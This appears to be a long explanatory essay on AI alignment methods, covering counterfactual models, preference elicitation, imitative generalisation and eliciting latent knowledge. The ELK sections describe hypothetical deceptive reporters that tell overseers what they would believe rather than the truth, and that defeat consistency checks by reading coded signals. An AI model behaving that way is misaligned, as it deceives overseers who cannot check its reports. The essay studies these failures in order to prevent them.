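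Some assumptions that the data cannot test are more reasonable than others. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) discusses monotonicity, the assumption that if a change makes an outcome more likely overall, it never prevents that outcome in a particular case. For Ana, this means there is no morning when she would cycle if the forecast were stormy but take the bus if it were clear. Monotonicity gives 0.69. The assumption seems right if her lapses come from flat tyres and bad nights, and wrong if she chooses more or less at random as she leaves the house.

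Monotonicity is not enough when there are more than two options. Oberst and Sontag give an example in which a change leaves the probability of the actual outcome at 0.25 and lowers that of another outcome from 0.30 to 0.25. Yet one mechanism that fits all the data implies that the change would have produced the outcome that became less likely. To exclude such results, they use a mechanism that adds a random bonus to each option's value and has the person pick the option with the highest total. The bonuses are drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail. This mechanism reproduces the logistic rule exactly, and in Ana's two-option case it again gives 0.69 if we keep the bonuses from the actual morning.

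An observer can work backwards from a choice to the bonuses behind it. *TACC* (2026) relies on the fact that, with Gumbel noise, the size of the winning total is independent of which option wins. The observer can therefore draw a winning total, draw lower totals for the other options, and subtract each option's value to get its bonus. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, use this method on AI language models, which choose each word by the same formula. They infer the bonuses behind a sentence, edit the model, and generate the sentence again with the same bonuses. They trace the idea of adding noise to each option to a 1927 theory of human judgement by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. They justify their choice of mechanism mainly by precedent, because the model's word probabilities do not determine it.

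Evidence can settle such a question in a few special cases. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2022), in *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions*, ask what a second expert would have said about a case that only one expert saw. If the experts do not confer, the probabilities of the second opinion, given the first, are the same whether or not the second expert was actually asked. Researchers can therefore check predictions by asking both experts. On 20,426 judgements of 1,560 photographs, a model in which similar experts share the same noise predicted the missing opinions more accurately than one without this causal structure. Ana's case is harder to test because she would remember Thursday's choice if she faced it again.

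The observer can still look for evidence other than Ana's choices. *What is a counterfactual* compares the problem to asking whether the dice would land the same way if a game were rerun. The answer depends on how the game uses its dice. If there was a puncture on Thursday, it would have been there under either forecast, so we should keep it when we imagine the other forecast. If Ana decides on a whim as she leaves the house, it makes more sense to draw the whim again. How people treat background causes when they imagine alternatives is a separate, psychological question.

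If one day's noise is unrelated to another's, a method that only predicts Ana's future choices can ignore the difference between the two versions. In both, the right prediction for the next morning with a clear forecast is 0.82. The difference matters when a method has to judge a particular past event, such as whether a false storm warning stopped her from taking a ride. The designer then has to add an assumption about the source of her lapses, because neither her Bayesian network nor the logistic rule supplies one.

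### Reading values from one brief question

Another approach is to look at how a person would react to an imagined situation, without a theory of how she arrives at that reaction. Most of what people value is not on their minds at any given moment. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong compares these values to a translator's knowledge, much of which comes to mind only when there is a sentence to translate. He proposes counting the judgements a person would make if something brought a subject to mind. For example, a friend's question or something on television might lead her to picture a situation and find one version of it better than another. Her judgement would count even if she didn't say it aloud.

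Armstrong represents each of these judgements as a comparison between two sets of values for some variables in the person's mental model. For example, she might imagine that two friends are sleeping together and a third friend is mistaken about it. If she values honesty, she judges this worse than the same situation without the mistake. The comparison includes no probabilities or arrows, so her mind need not be a Bayesian network, but the observer must know which real situations her mental picture stands for.

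A question counts as what Armstrong calls a one-step hypothetical only if it is short and is the first such question in its period, which might be a week. These limits are meant to stop the AI system from changing a person's values instead of reading them. The question may be about something she has never considered, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Armstrong describes the method as a first tentative step towards coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to base an AI's goals on what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

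Only one question can be the first a person is asked, so the AI system would have to estimate most of the answers she would have given if each of thousands of questions had come first. The answers would also conflict. In one of Armstrong's examples, the price a person gives for a small violin depends on the time of day and on whether the questioner mentions that the violin is handmade. The AI could take the average or try to work out which of these influences she would endorse. In practice, it could ask only one or two questions before the questioning changed her attitude to the violin and partly shaped her later answers.

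Suppose the AI asks Ana whether she would give up cycling in return for free taxis, and she says no without much thought. She may now see herself as someone who doesn't give up cycling, and answer the next question to match. A reader of Armstrong's post asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force a choice that people then stick to, and Armstrong replied that they do a bit of both. The AI could avoid the problem if it had a good enough simulation of Ana to restart before each question, but building that simulation would require a human model.

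Another reader objected that the early answers may be the tainted ones, since we usually think that opinions improve with longer thought. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives an example that seems to support this. Someone choosing between saving a relic and saving a life might think that no object is worth a life. Or she might think that millions have worshipped the relic, so saving it justifies losing one life. Each thought involves one mental model and one comparison, and a brief question captures whichever comes to her first. If she thought for longer, she could weigh one against the other.

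The objection is strongest when the first answer rests on a mistake. If Ana turns down a ride because she forgets how uncommon storms are, five more minutes with the numbers would bring her closer to what she wants. But if she instead answered fifty more questions chosen by an AI system, she could reach quite different conclusions depending on their order. Armstrong's limit protects her from such steering, but it leaves the AI with hasty answers, which Armstrong expects to contradict each other more often than answers to familiar questions do.

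### Four ways to suppose that something is false

Anyone who asks a hypothetical question must also decide what stays the same in the imagined situation. Armstrong uses a murder trial to distinguish four kinds of counterfactual. RM is accused of killing Tybalt. A journalist giving evidence blurts out that RM took part in a brawl with the Capulets, and the judge tells the jury to disregard the remark. One juror has also seen RM's tattoo, which marks him as a member of the Montague gang, and knows that the whole gang joined the brawl. The juror thinks that anyone who took part is of bad character and therefore probably guilty, but has to reason as if RM had not been at the brawl.

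| Kind of counterfactual | What the juror does | What the juror ends up believing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Sets the brawl to "false" and cuts it off from its causes, but keeps everything observed in court | RM is in the gang but somehow missed the brawl. The remarks in court need an explanation, perhaps a conspiracy to frame RM, which suggests that he is innocent |
| Evidential | Treats RM's absence from the brawl as a fact and cuts no arrows | The tattoo needs an explanation too, perhaps a mad tattooist who works on people in their sleep |
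| Closest world | Changes a few observations, so that nobody mentioned a brawl and RM has no tattoo | There is no conspiracy, and the remaining evidence decides the verdict |
| Closest model | Reasons as a similar juror would who lacked this special knowledge | An ordinary juror's verdict on an ordinary defendant |

The closest model is useful when the juror knows so much that changing a few observations isn't enough. If RM is an old friend who spent days planning the brawl in front of the juror, a world without the brawl would contradict years of memories. The juror can more easily imagine being someone on the same jury who has never met RM. Expert knowledge can also cause this problem. Most people can easily suppose that the dinosaurs died out 55 million years ago, but an expert on fossils would have to give up much of what she knows to do so.

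Armstrong's causal version differs from Pearl's three steps because it holds the remarks in court fixed. Pearl's procedure would recompute them as effects of the brawl, so nobody would have mentioned a brawl, and the conspiracy would disappear. The tattoo would remain, because RM's gang membership is a cause of the brawl. But the answer still depends on the direction of that causal arrow. If the brawl was the gang's initiation ceremony, it caused RM's membership, and the membership would disappear along with the brawl.

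The right kind of counterfactual depends on why someone is asking. The judge wants a fair trial, so the juror should not acquit RM because of an imaginary conspiracy. Suppose instead that an AI system that plans a city's streets wants to predict what Ana would think of a new cycle lane if she did not cycle. The evidential version would have to include an explanation for the bike in her hallway. The closest world contains an Ana who never took up cycling, while the closest model might leave out most of her experience and produce the opinion of a typical bus passenger. That Ana and the typical passenger might well disagree about the lane. To identify either one, the system needs a measure of how far apart two worlds or two minds are, which a Bayesian network does not supply.

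### Imitative generalisation

People cannot give useful judgements about things they do not understand, however carefully someone words the question. Imitative generalisation, a scheme that Christiano and colleagues discuss, is meant to give people the missing knowledge in a form they can use. Beth Barnes explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, using the example of sorting dog photos by breed.

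The people in the example know what dogs are but cannot name the breeds. They have a set of labelled photos in which every husky stands on snow, and they want labels for a new set in which some huskies are on grass. A neural network trained on the labelled photos may learn that white pixels in the bottom half of a picture mean "husky", a rule that works perfectly on those photos but fails on grass. People would find it more plausible that "husky" refers to the large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and the scheme uses this judgement.

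1. People judge how plausible various pieces of written guidance are, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf". A machine-learning model learns to imitate these judgements.
2. People judge how likely each label is for a photo if they accept a given piece of guidance. A model learns to imitate these judgements too.
3. A search looks for the guidance with the highest score, as defined below. As the search moves to new kinds of guidance, people judge some of those as well, and the models train on the new judgements.
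4. People read the winning guidance and use it to label a sample of the new photos. A model learns to imitate them and labels the rest.

The score adds the plausibility of the guidance to how well it lets people predict the known labels:

score(guidance) = log P(guidance) + Σ log P(label | photo, guidance)

Both probabilities come from people, or from models that imitate them. In practice, Barnes would ask people which of two options is more plausible, since few people could state the probability of a paragraph.

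Suppose there are 100 labelled photos, and people find the wolf guidance 1,000 times as plausible as the snow guidance. If both lead people to give each correct label a probability of 0.90, the wolf guidance scores higher by log 1,000, or 6.9. But if the snow guidance raises that probability to 0.97, it gains 100 × (log 0.97 − log 0.90) = 7.5 and scores higher overall. Longer guidance that described the dog and mentioned that these photos show snow might score higher than both, but only if the search finds it. People's common sense therefore does less to prevent a bad result as the data grow, unless good guidance is among the candidates.

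The search corresponds to Bayes' rule, with people supplying the starting probabilities and the likelihoods. If the guidance can express any set of beliefs that a perfect Bayesian reasoner might reach, the best guidance produces the same predictions that reasoner would make after seeing all the data. The procedure doesn't require a graph of anyone's mind. If Ana read that the storm forecast had become more accurate, the scheme would ask her what she now believes, or query a model trained on people's answers, and use the response without having to calculate what she should believe.

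The procedure can be run on people who are not Bayesian networks, but it may no longer correspond to Bayes' rule. If people's judgements of plausibility change with the wording, the same idea gets different scores in different words, and the search will favour the wording people find most convincing. A search through millions of texts might also find one that persuades people without informing them. A model that imitates their judgements perfectly would make this worse, because it would also reproduce their gullibility. Armstrong's concern about questions that change the person also applies, since the guidance is meant to change what people believe.

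Barnes describes the scheme as closer to a research proposal than an algorithm. It needs people to keep supplying many judgements as the search proceeds, and models good enough to imitate those judgements. Searching through long texts is hard because there is no gradient to follow from a bad text to a better one. To narrow the search, people could propose guidance themselves, and a model could learn to imitate their proposals. Guidance on a large subject might also be too long for anyone to read, in which case people would need trustworthy AI help to find the parts that matter.

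The most serious difficulty is that words may not be able to convey the knowledge. Dog breeds are easier to teach with pictures than with descriptions, and it is unclear what text would let a person predict how a protein folds. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling the photos. Text alone would have to take her through the calculations pixel by pixel, but she could manage with a neural network whose parts had labels such as "floppy ears" and "fluffy coat". The guidance could therefore be a network with written notes on what its parts detect. The notes might be wrong, and calling a snow detector a husky detector would not reduce accuracy on the labelled photos. A person who understood the network well enough to check could notice the mistake by seeing that snow set off the "husky" detector without any contribution from ears or fur.

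Some experimental evidence suggests that people can use guidance written by machines. In *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (2024), AI agents alternate between producing rules in ordinary language, with help from language models, and learning to act on those rules. The tasks include navigating a maze and reconstructing images. In three studies with human participants, the learned rules significantly improved people's performance. But the agents could learn even when a rule did not fully describe what to do, whereas imitative generalisation needs the guidance to include everything that matters for people's judgements. Christiano and colleagues do not think imitative generalisation is enough to make an AI system report honestly, since the system may have information that the guidance leaves out.

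## Translating an AI's knowledge into a human's Bayesian network

An AI system may have worked out something that no written guidance conveys to people, and the obvious remedy is to ask it. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting an honest answer "eliciting latent knowledge", where "latent" describes facts that the people asking cannot observe. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault.

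### The vault and the two reporters

The system operates the vault's doors and traps. Its predictor takes the first part of a camera video and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the rest of the video. People judge how good the predicted video looks, and the system searches for the actions with the best-looking result. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. If one of them lets a robber take the diamond but leaves a picture of it in front of the camera, the predicted video will look as good as if the diamond were safe.

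In the test case, the predictor is a Bayesian network whose nodes might represent things like the voltage on a wire or the position of a robber. It fixes the nodes for the first part of the video and the actions, calculates the joint distribution of all the other nodes, and uses that distribution to predict the second part of the video. If it predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a robber will put a screen in front of the camera, the screen must affect the distribution somewhere. The information about the screen is therefore in the network, but nobody knows which nodes hold it.

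The person has a different network. She watches the whole video, looks at the actions, infers the probable values of her own nodes, and uses the relevant ones to answer "Is the diamond in the room?" The reporter learns from answers she gave when a weak AI ran the vault and any tampering was obvious, so those answers are all correct.

Two different reporters would fit these examples. The direct translator has a function for each of the person's nodes that calculates its value from the AI's nodes. Suppose the AI has a node for what is at each point in space, while the person has one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The function finds the point where the diamond is and picks the value that describes it. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, and calculates what the person would conclude from them.

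| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A robber walks out with the diamond | An empty pedestal | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A robber slowly puts up a screen with a picture of the diamond, then takes the diamond | A flicker, then the diamond | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A robber puts up the screen between two frames, then takes the diamond | The diamond | Gone | Safe | Not in the training data |

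To put numbers on the last row, suppose the person thinks that there is a theft on 1% of nights, that one robber in ten uses a screen, and that a screen causes a flicker 95% of the time. When she sees the diamond and no flicker, her probability that it is gone is

(0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05) / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 0.00005

or about 1 in 20,000. The predictor might put it at 99%, because it has worked out that these particular actions raise the screen between two frames. The human simulator has access to that conclusion but ignores it.

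Both reporters get every training example right, so training does not favor the honest one. If the person makes even one predictable mistake in her labels, the human simulator scores better in training because it copies the mistake. Christiano and colleagues set such mistakes aside because they think the problem is hard enough without them.

The human simulator requires only that the person's answers be predictable from what she sees, which could be true of any kind of mind, but the direct translator requires her to have variables that it can fill in.

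### Labels from people who know more

One remedy is to get the labels from someone who knows more than the video shows. A trusted person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and labels the recording himself. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and exploits flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and says the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates the observer now gets this example wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

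But the reporter could simulate a more thorough observer, who checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter misses the operator's trick only when the predictor has missed it too, and then the direct translator is also wrong, so the training data don't favor either reporter. If the AI later finds an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows, the simulated observer has no variable for that fact, and the reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

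The remedy doesn't use the network, but the counterexample needs it to define the thorough observer precisely, as one who makes "the best possible inference in the person's network". For a real person, someone would have to specify what she would conclude if she thought of everything she could. That is much vaguer, but the failure doesn't depend on the exact specification. A reporter that simulated a committee of clever people with a year to study each recording would fail in the same way.

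AI assistants could also teach the operator new science so that he could use and label more sophisticated tricks. Christiano and colleagues object that gradient descent, which trains an AI by gradually adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors, may discover things more efficiently than any process that people can follow. For example, a system that predicts how proteins fold may need many fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. They want a method that adds only a little to the resources needed to train the AI, and teaching people everything it knows might add far more.

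Imitative generalisation avoids this problem by searching directly for the change to a person's beliefs that would let her predict best. As a counterexample, the best network may have no node for "diamond" or "robber", or may keep the node but change its meaning. The person could then predict every video and still be unable to say whether the diamond is in the room. Christiano and colleagues compare her to someone who receives the computer code for our universe from aliens. She could use the code to predict everything, but she would still have to work out which parts of it correspond to furniture. They think she might recognise the right match once she saw it, but they want to know how she would do so for any model she might receive.

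This counterexample depends more on treating the mind as a network. Replacing a network's nodes removes the old concepts, but people do not usually learn that way. A physicist who learns that a table is mostly empty space can still tell whether there is a table in the room. A builder in the research game could reasonably object that the network leaves out this property of human learning. That objection probably doesn't rescue the method, because the search rewards plausible guidance that predicts well, whether or not it explains how the new model relates to tables. The physicist might keep both her old concept and the new model, with no way to translate between them.

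### Thinking through a simulated person

The scheme in *ELK Proposal* is meant to make honest translation useful to the AI. The predictor processes a video for a while, then an encoder writes its conclusions into the beliefs of a simulated person. She reasons for some time, a decoder converts her conclusions back, and the predictor finishes processing the video. To answer a question, the reporter reads her beliefs after the encoder has written the predictor's final conclusions into them.

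If the encoder only gave her the beliefs she would form from the video, it would waste her thinking time and the predictions would be worse. But the encoder might translate honestly while her thinking is needed for prediction, then switch to simulating her when it is time to report. To prevent this, training randomly varies when the handover happens and how much of the thinking she does, so that the encoder cannot distinguish the two situations.

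Imaginary cameras already defeat this scheme, and the AI could also get useful work out of a person in other ways without informing her. A reader of the post suggested that the encoder could show her several video clips and ask which looks most realistic. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of 197 entries to a contest for solutions, describes another trick against a similar design. The AI makes the simulated person falsely believe that a computer in the corner is running some calculation and that everything depends on its output. She then spends her time on that calculation, which the predictor needs, and learns nothing about the diamond.

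These tricks would work on anyone who can compare clips or do sums, so a more realistic model of her would not help. The post's author thinks there is a 90% chance that no simple design avoids every counterexample.

### Looking inside the AI

Other remedies keep the labels as they are and penalise the reporter for how it reaches its answers. A penalty on complexity, for example, is meant to favour a direct translator, which is more like a dictionary, over a human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of a person. But the human simulator could be the simpler of the two if the predictor is large enough, because the dictionary may have to grow with the predictor while the model of the person stays the same size.

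Christiano and colleagues find a penalty on computing time more promising. The human simulator must work through the person's reasoning from the beginning, while the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already calculated. This advantage disappears if the person's reasoning takes little computation to simulate. The penalty may therefore work less well with a realistic person, because exact inference in a large network is extremely slow, whereas people rely on shortcuts that a reporter could copy quickly. A person who had a great deal of time and AI help would be slower to simulate.

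Favoring faster reporters can also select one that gives wrong answers. A robber might first tamper with the camera, then take the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the predictor has calculated that the tampering will succeed, a reporter can predict that the person will believe the diamond is safe. The predictor would have to keep calculating to determine whether the robber takes the diamond. The fastest reporter may therefore be one that stops early and gives the person's mistaken answer.

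Two of the contest entries show that whether a remedy works can depend on what kind of model the predictor is. One uses a series of attempted thefts in which the screen goes up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until the tenth attempt is too quick for the camera. The direct translator answers "gone" every time. The human simulator answers "gone" nine times and then "safe", although the tenth attempt is almost the same as the ninth. This suggests penalising reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state changes slightly. But as the Alignment Research Center points out, a predictor might store its beliefs as sentences. Adding the word "not" changes a sentence only slightly but reverses its meaning, so the direct translator's answers would jump too.

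The other entry, by Abram Demski, uses interventions. Suppose the reporter's answer is that the diamond is safe. The method makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that switches this answer to "gone", then recalculates everything that depends on the changed part. The reporter then answers further questions, such as whether the pedestal is empty, and a person judges whether the answers fit together.

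The Alignment Research Center says that this method makes most sense if the predictor is literally a Bayesian network. A predictor without fixed places for facts may have no clear part to change. A dishonest reporter could then use some part of the predictor's state as a signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates the person. If the method alters the signal, the reporter reads the change as a coded message, such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and simulates how the person would answer under that supposition. Its answers are then perfectly consistent with each other but give no information about the real diamond.

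### The impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that correct labels alone cannot guarantee an honest AI. The paper describes the AI's surroundings with a causal influence diagram, a decision network whose arrows represent causes. In one example, an AI reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind, and developers ask it whether the sun was shining. Nobody records sunshine, so the developers cannot check its answer.

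Their main definitions are as follows:

- An agent is a rule that gives a way of behaving for every possible change to the environment. It is robustly capable if its behaviour gets the highest expected score under each of those changes.
- An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable given what it observes. A football referee who trusts a linesman who is right 99% of the time gives an honest decision even when the linesman is wrong.
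- The evaluator scores an answer 1 if it matches the evaluator's own best guess and 0 otherwise. An evaluation simulator is an agent that always gives the answer the evaluator would consider correct. The human simulator is one example.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in the training environments but makes some in at least one other environment. It also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any agent that is robustly capable in training. Under these assumptions, training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

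The proof compares two scoring rules. One rewards the agent for giving the answer most likely to be true, and the other rewards it for matching the evaluator. Because the evaluator is never wrong in training, exactly the same training behaviour is best under both rules. An agent that matches the evaluator in every environment therefore has a perfect training record under both, so an indifferent strategy may produce it. Where the evaluator is wrong, this agent gives the same wrong answer. For example, an AI could learn to judge computer code from an engineer's correct labels, and later approve code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

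This argument uses the causal diagram only to define "environment" and "belief" precisely, and the proof doesn't depend on the arrows. It requires some training situations, a situation outside them, two scoring rules that agree in training but disagree in that outside situation, and a strategy that treats all agents with perfect records equally. Only the evaluator's verdicts matter, so the argument works whether the evaluator reasons like a Bayesian network or guesses.

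A companion theorem does rely on the diagram. Under this theorem, every robustly capable agent is dishonest if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. Friedl and colleagues show that the agent believes something other than what it says by using Richens and Everitt's result that capable agents must have learned an accurate causal model. That result holds for almost all environments in which the best decision depends on the circumstances and the agent's answer affects nothing except its score. The main theorem does not need these conditions.

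The theorem is weaker than the title suggests. It shows only that training may go wrong, and only for indifferent strategies. A strategy that favours fast reporters, or uses information about a reporter's internal workings, may not be indifferent. Christiano and colleagues considered penalties because they had already noticed that the two reporters have the same training record. Friedl and colleagues make that observation precise but do not show that every penalty must fail.

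They also assume that the AI and the developers use the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of these variables. The AI in the theorem therefore does not need to translate anything. It can fail to be honest even when its variable "diamond" means exactly what people mean by the word.

### The defence of the simplification

Christiano and colleagues expect a realistic AI to reason messily, using rules of thumb, deduction and methods nobody has thought of yet. But they think it would probably also do something like inference in a Bayesian network, so a solution would have to handle that as well as the rest. They had also found similar counterexamples in other simple test cases. None of their algorithms is specialised to networks, so none has a step that would stop working just because people are not networks.

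This is convincing as a defence of the failures. The human simulator requires a person whose answers are predictable, and the impossibility theorem assumes only that the evaluator is sometimes wrong. Real people make the failure more likely, because each predictable mistake they make gives the human simulator an advantage in training. The methods already fail in the relatively easy case of a person with a Bayesian network and perfect labels.

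The defence gives much weaker support to any method that might succeed. An algorithm that isn't specialised to networks will run on real people, but its answers may not be honest. The contest entries on sudden jumps and interventions show this danger, since each is more plausible if the AI's model has fixed variables than if the AI is a predictor that stores sentences. The person's model could cause similar trouble. For instance, if her concepts shift with the wording of a question, a reporter that fills in fixed variables has no stable target.

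Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say precisely what the functions in the direct translator should do, or even why such functions should exist. Their rough idea is that the AI's model and the person's both correspond to reality in some way, and a translation should combine the two correspondences. They can postpone the problem because they look for unambiguous failures. Almost any account of the human mind implies that "the diamond is safe" is the wrong answer when a robber has it in his bag. Which account is right matters more when the person's concept is less clear than "diamond".

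### The pointers problem

People mostly value things that they believe exist behind their observations, which are latent variables in their own models of the world. The owner of the vault wants to keep the diamond, not just a video of it, and Ana wants to be dry, whatever the forecast. To act on someone's values, an AI system has to work out what those variables refer to, which alignment researchers call the pointers problem. This is especially difficult because a variable that matters to a person may match nothing in the AI's model.

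*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an artificial agent that replaces its model of the world with a better one and wants to keep its values. The old values are a function U that gives a number to each state of the old model. The method constructs a function φ that assigns a state of the old model to each state of the new one, and then defines

value of a new state s = U(φ(s))

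For Ana, φ would classify every pattern of pressure and wind as "storm" or "calm". If she hates rain, cycling through a pattern that φ classifies as a storm is worth −4 to her, and cycling through any other pattern is worth +2. φ should depend on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states, and should make their predictions as similar as possible.

The method needs both models written down, though neither has to be a Bayesian network. An artificial agent may have its old model stored, but nobody has a written copy of Ana's. The method also picks the closest available match, even when every match is poor.

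In Christiano and colleagues' example of a poor match, a person believes that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI's model has viruses and no miasma. Ten people fall ill after a party. If miasma is the only way she can explain the cluster, they think the AI should tell her that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern she calls miasma. They think the AI should not tell her this if someone poisoned the people on the guest list, because the resemblance is then a coincidence. But they would not count a wrong answer about miasma as a clear failure, since her concept is too vague to settle what the right answer is.

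The structure of her beliefs can sometimes help. If she dislikes miasma only because she thinks it causes flu, an AI that knows this can translate "flu" and ignore the miasma. The same inference from one value to another predicts Miriam's attitude to a vaccine. If she wants clean air for its own sake, but her idea of it mixes up smells with infection, the AI has to decide which of the two she cares about. Her network would show that she values clean air, but it wouldn't show what that variable should become in a better model.

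Christiano and colleagues hope to avoid most such decisions. They think an AI may only need to answer plain questions, such as whether people are alive and healthy and whether anyone has interfered with their thinking. A person would use the answers to choose whom to trust with later decisions, usually herself a day later. That person would choose in the same way, and after many steps the person choosing might understand enough to judge things the first person has no concepts for. This leaves less to translate, but the AI must predict what a long series of future people would decide. That requires an accurate model of how people change their minds, which a Bayesian network may not provide.

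### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions that guarantee a translation exists. They consider two Bayesian agents who make the same predictions about what they will observe but explain their observations with different latent variables. They call one agent's variable a natural latent if it meets conditions that let her be sure it is a function of the other agent's variables.

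In the simplest case, the observations come in two parts, such as readings from two rain gauges on opposite sides of Ana's city. "Storm" is a natural latent if we can tell from either gauge alone whether there was a storm and if, once we know that, we can learn nothing more about one gauge's reading from the exact reading on the other.

Now suppose an AI explains the same readings with pressure and wind speed at a million points, and these variables also account for everything the two gauges have in common. Once we know the values of all the AI's variables, the northern gauge gives us no more information about the southern one. But if we were still unsure whether there was a storm, we could find out from the northern gauge, and that would give us information about the southern one. So the AI's variables must determine whether there was a storm, which means there is a function from them to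 Ana's variable.

This argument uses probabilities but not the arrows of a Bayesian network, so it covers any two agents who each have a single probability distribution over their observations and latent variables, whether that distribution comes from a Bayesian network or a probabilistic program. It does not cover a person whose beliefs don't form a single distribution. Wentworth and Lorell prove that their results still hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately, which is important because no real gauge is perfect. They also see plenty of evidence that different minds arrive at similar concepts, including the fact that people can understand each other's language.

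The vault is a hard case for this approach. The theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions, but the AI is useful because it predicts better than people do. Its conditions also require the observations to reveal the latent variable, and the video does not reveal a perfect theft.

The approximate version does not solve this, because all of the error it allows could fall on the hidden thefts. Suppose only 1 in 20,000 normal-looking videos hides a theft. The video is then almost perfect evidence of whether the diamond is there, and an approximate guarantee can allow for an error that small. But the human simulator is wrong about only 1 in 20,000 normal-looking videos, so a guarantee that some translation is nearly always right does not distinguish it from the direct translator. Hidden thefts may also stop being rare if the AI starts to search for plans that look good on camera.

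## How people's own counterfactual reasoning departs from the network

Even if an AI system could translate everything it knew into Ana's terms, it would still depend on how she used the translation. Many useful questions to ask her are about things that never happened, such as whether a morning would have gone better if she had travelled another way. Pearl's three-step procedure computes the answer her network implies, but psychologists have found that people often answer differently.

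### How much of the actual day people keep

Suppose Thursday was stormy and the forecast was for a storm. If the forecast had been clear, would there still have been a storm? Under Pearl's procedure the answer is certainly yes, because the forecast is changed from outside and every background cause stays as it was. But it is also natural to think that a clear forecast would have meant a calm day. This kind of inference, in which a person changes a cause to explain an imagined effect, is called backtracking, and Pearl's procedure never does it. Another example is that if a cat that fell into a pond had not got wet, it probably would not have fallen in. Lucas and Kemp discuss backtracking in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*.

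Lucas and Kemp's extended structural model allows it. Each background cause keeps its actual value in the imagined world with probability s, which they call stability. Otherwise the person draws it again from its usual probabilities:

P(imagined value | actual value) = s × (1 if they match, 0 if not) + (1 − s) × P(imagined value)

The model also distinguishes two readings of "if the forecast had been clear": an intervention, in which someone faked the forecast, and an observation, in which it came out clear on its own.

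To apply this to Ana, suppose again that the forecasting service has a fault on one day in five and then publishes the opposite of the truth. Lucas and Kemp's data fit best with s = 0.53. The imagined Thursday therefore starts with a storm probability of 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.30 = 0.67, and if someone faked the forecast, that is the final answer. If the forecast came out clear by itself, Ana has to explain it, either by a storm and a fault or by a calm day and no fault. There was no fault on the actual Thursday, so a fault has probability 0.47 × 0.20 = 0.094, and

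P(storm | clear forecast) = (0.67 × 0.094) / (0.67 × 0.094 + 0.33 × 0.906) = 0.17

Pearl's account is the special case in which s = 1 and the premise is an intervention, and it gives a probability of 1. At s = 0, Ana ignores what actually happened on Thursday, and the probabilities are 0.30 for a faked forecast and 0.10 for a genuine one.

Stability also bears on whether to keep Ana's choice noise when we imagine a different forecast, a question that could not be settled from her commuting record. Keeping the noise gave a 0.69 probability that she would have cycled, and drawing it afresh gave 0.82. Someone who holds her tastes fixed and gives her choice noise a stability of 0.53 would put the probability at 0.75. That figure describes how people imagine Thursday and is not evidence about what Ana would have done.

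All of this fits within the Bayesian framework. We can draw the network twice, once for the actual day and once for the imagined one, with an arrow from each background cause to its copy. This gives a larger Bayesian network, and we can compute every number above by ordinary conditioning on it.

### Hormones in mice

Lucas and Kemp ran six experiments about invented hormones in mice, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. They recruited 111 people for the counterfactual questions and kept the 64 who made no mistakes on questions with obvious answers. Participants said whether a hormone would be present and how confident they were, and Lucas and Kemp converted each answer and its confidence rating into a probability.

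In the simplest experiment, two unrelated hormones are both rare, and one mouse has both. Participants judged whether the mouse would still have hormone B if hormone A had been absent. Pearl's account implies that it certainly would. The average answer was 0.53 when the question was about observing that A was absent, and 0.72 when it was about a special food preventing A. The extended model gives 0.58 in both cases, so it doesn't account for the difference. Lucas and Kemp suggest that some participants suspected a hidden common cause of the two hormones.

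A separate group, who were not told that this mouse had B, gave average answers of 0.41 and 0.46. Yet the story said that only "a very small number" of mice had the hormone, which participants typically took to mean about 10 in 100. People's answers evidently drift towards the middle of the scale even when they have no observed case to preserve, so part of what looks like medium stability may be uncertainty. Uncertainty probably doesn't explain all of it, because when Lucas and Kemp added random guessing to Pearl's account, its errors shrank a great deal but were still more than twice those of the extended model.

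The other experiments tested more specific predictions. In one, A causes B, B causes C, and the mouse has all three. People were more likely to think the mouse would still have A when they imagined that a food had blocked B than when they imagined observing that B was absent. On Pearl's account, the mouse would still have A in both cases. In another experiment, A and B can each produce C, and nearly all mice have both A and B, but this mouse has none of the three. The smallest change that would give it C is to add just one of the two causes. When people imagined that the mouse had C, they judged A and B each more likely than not to be present, which suggests that they do not consider only the closest possible world.

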